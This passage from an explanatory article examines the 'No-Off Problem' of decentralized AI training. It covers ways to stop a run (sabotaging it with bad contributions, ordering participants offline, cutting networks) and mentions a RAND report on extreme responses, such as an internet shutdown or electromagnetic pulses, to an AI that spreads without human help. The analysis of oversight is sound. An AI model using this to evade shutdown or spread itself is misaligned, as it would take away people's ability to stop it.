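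Long considers an emergency measure in which opponents join the run and deliberately contribute bad work until the model stops improving. This would be expensive and would work only if the run's checks were imperfect. Covenant-72B's scoring system was designed to reject such contributions, and a run's organizers can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. As developers get better at rejecting bad work, this way of stopping a run becomes less effective.

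Governments could instead order participants in their own countries to disconnect, or make it harder for them to collect payments. Either could work against a small number of professional participants with expensive servers. Both would be much slower against hundreds of volunteers in many countries. Restricting a cryptocurrency used for payment would also affect people who own it for other reasons.

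### The network

Long writes that physically disrupting communications may be the only option left if better checks defeat attempts to derail a run. If a company joins its sites with private fiber, the disruption could be quite precise, because the cable may carry nothing else. But a government that can order the company to disconnect the cable can usually order it to stop training too.

A training run over the public internet has no dedicated cable that a government could cut. Barnett mentions a RAND report on extreme responses to an AI system that spreads without human help, including trying to shut down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be certain to work, since some data centers have shielding. They would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services. A government seems unlikely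 to do this to stop a training run unless it expected a catastrophe.

### Whether openness lowers the risk

Long regards the No-Off Problem as the most significant long-term risk of decentralized training, but argues that such training would make AI safer overall. The model's design and training data would be public, so outsiders could look for flaws that a company might conceal. Shared ownership would give smaller countries and groups a say, and cooperation could reduce the pressure on companies to race. No participant could extract the whole model, so nobody could secretly retrain it to remove its safeguards, as people can with a model they download.

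Kryś and colleagues see some similar benefits. Collectively owned models could keep a few companies from gaining too much power. Decentralized methods might also let people train models on their private data without handing it over, which could make the models more useful to them.

Long's case for lower overall risk is weaker than the case for these benefits. People can use public data to examine how a model learned, but not to reliably predict what it will do or to stop it. A large decentralized network might reduce racing by bringing rivals together, or it might become one more competitor. Long, whose company would profit from such networks, also relies on nobody being able to extract the model for less than the cost of retraining it. Long leaves the technical details of such a system to later work.

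Requiring many owners to agree before anyone can change a model makes it harder for one malicious participant to misuse it, but also prevents one responsible participant from turning it off. Long proposes that the owners govern the model together. That arrangement would have to include a shutdown procedure from the start, because owners who earn money from a model have little reason to add one later.
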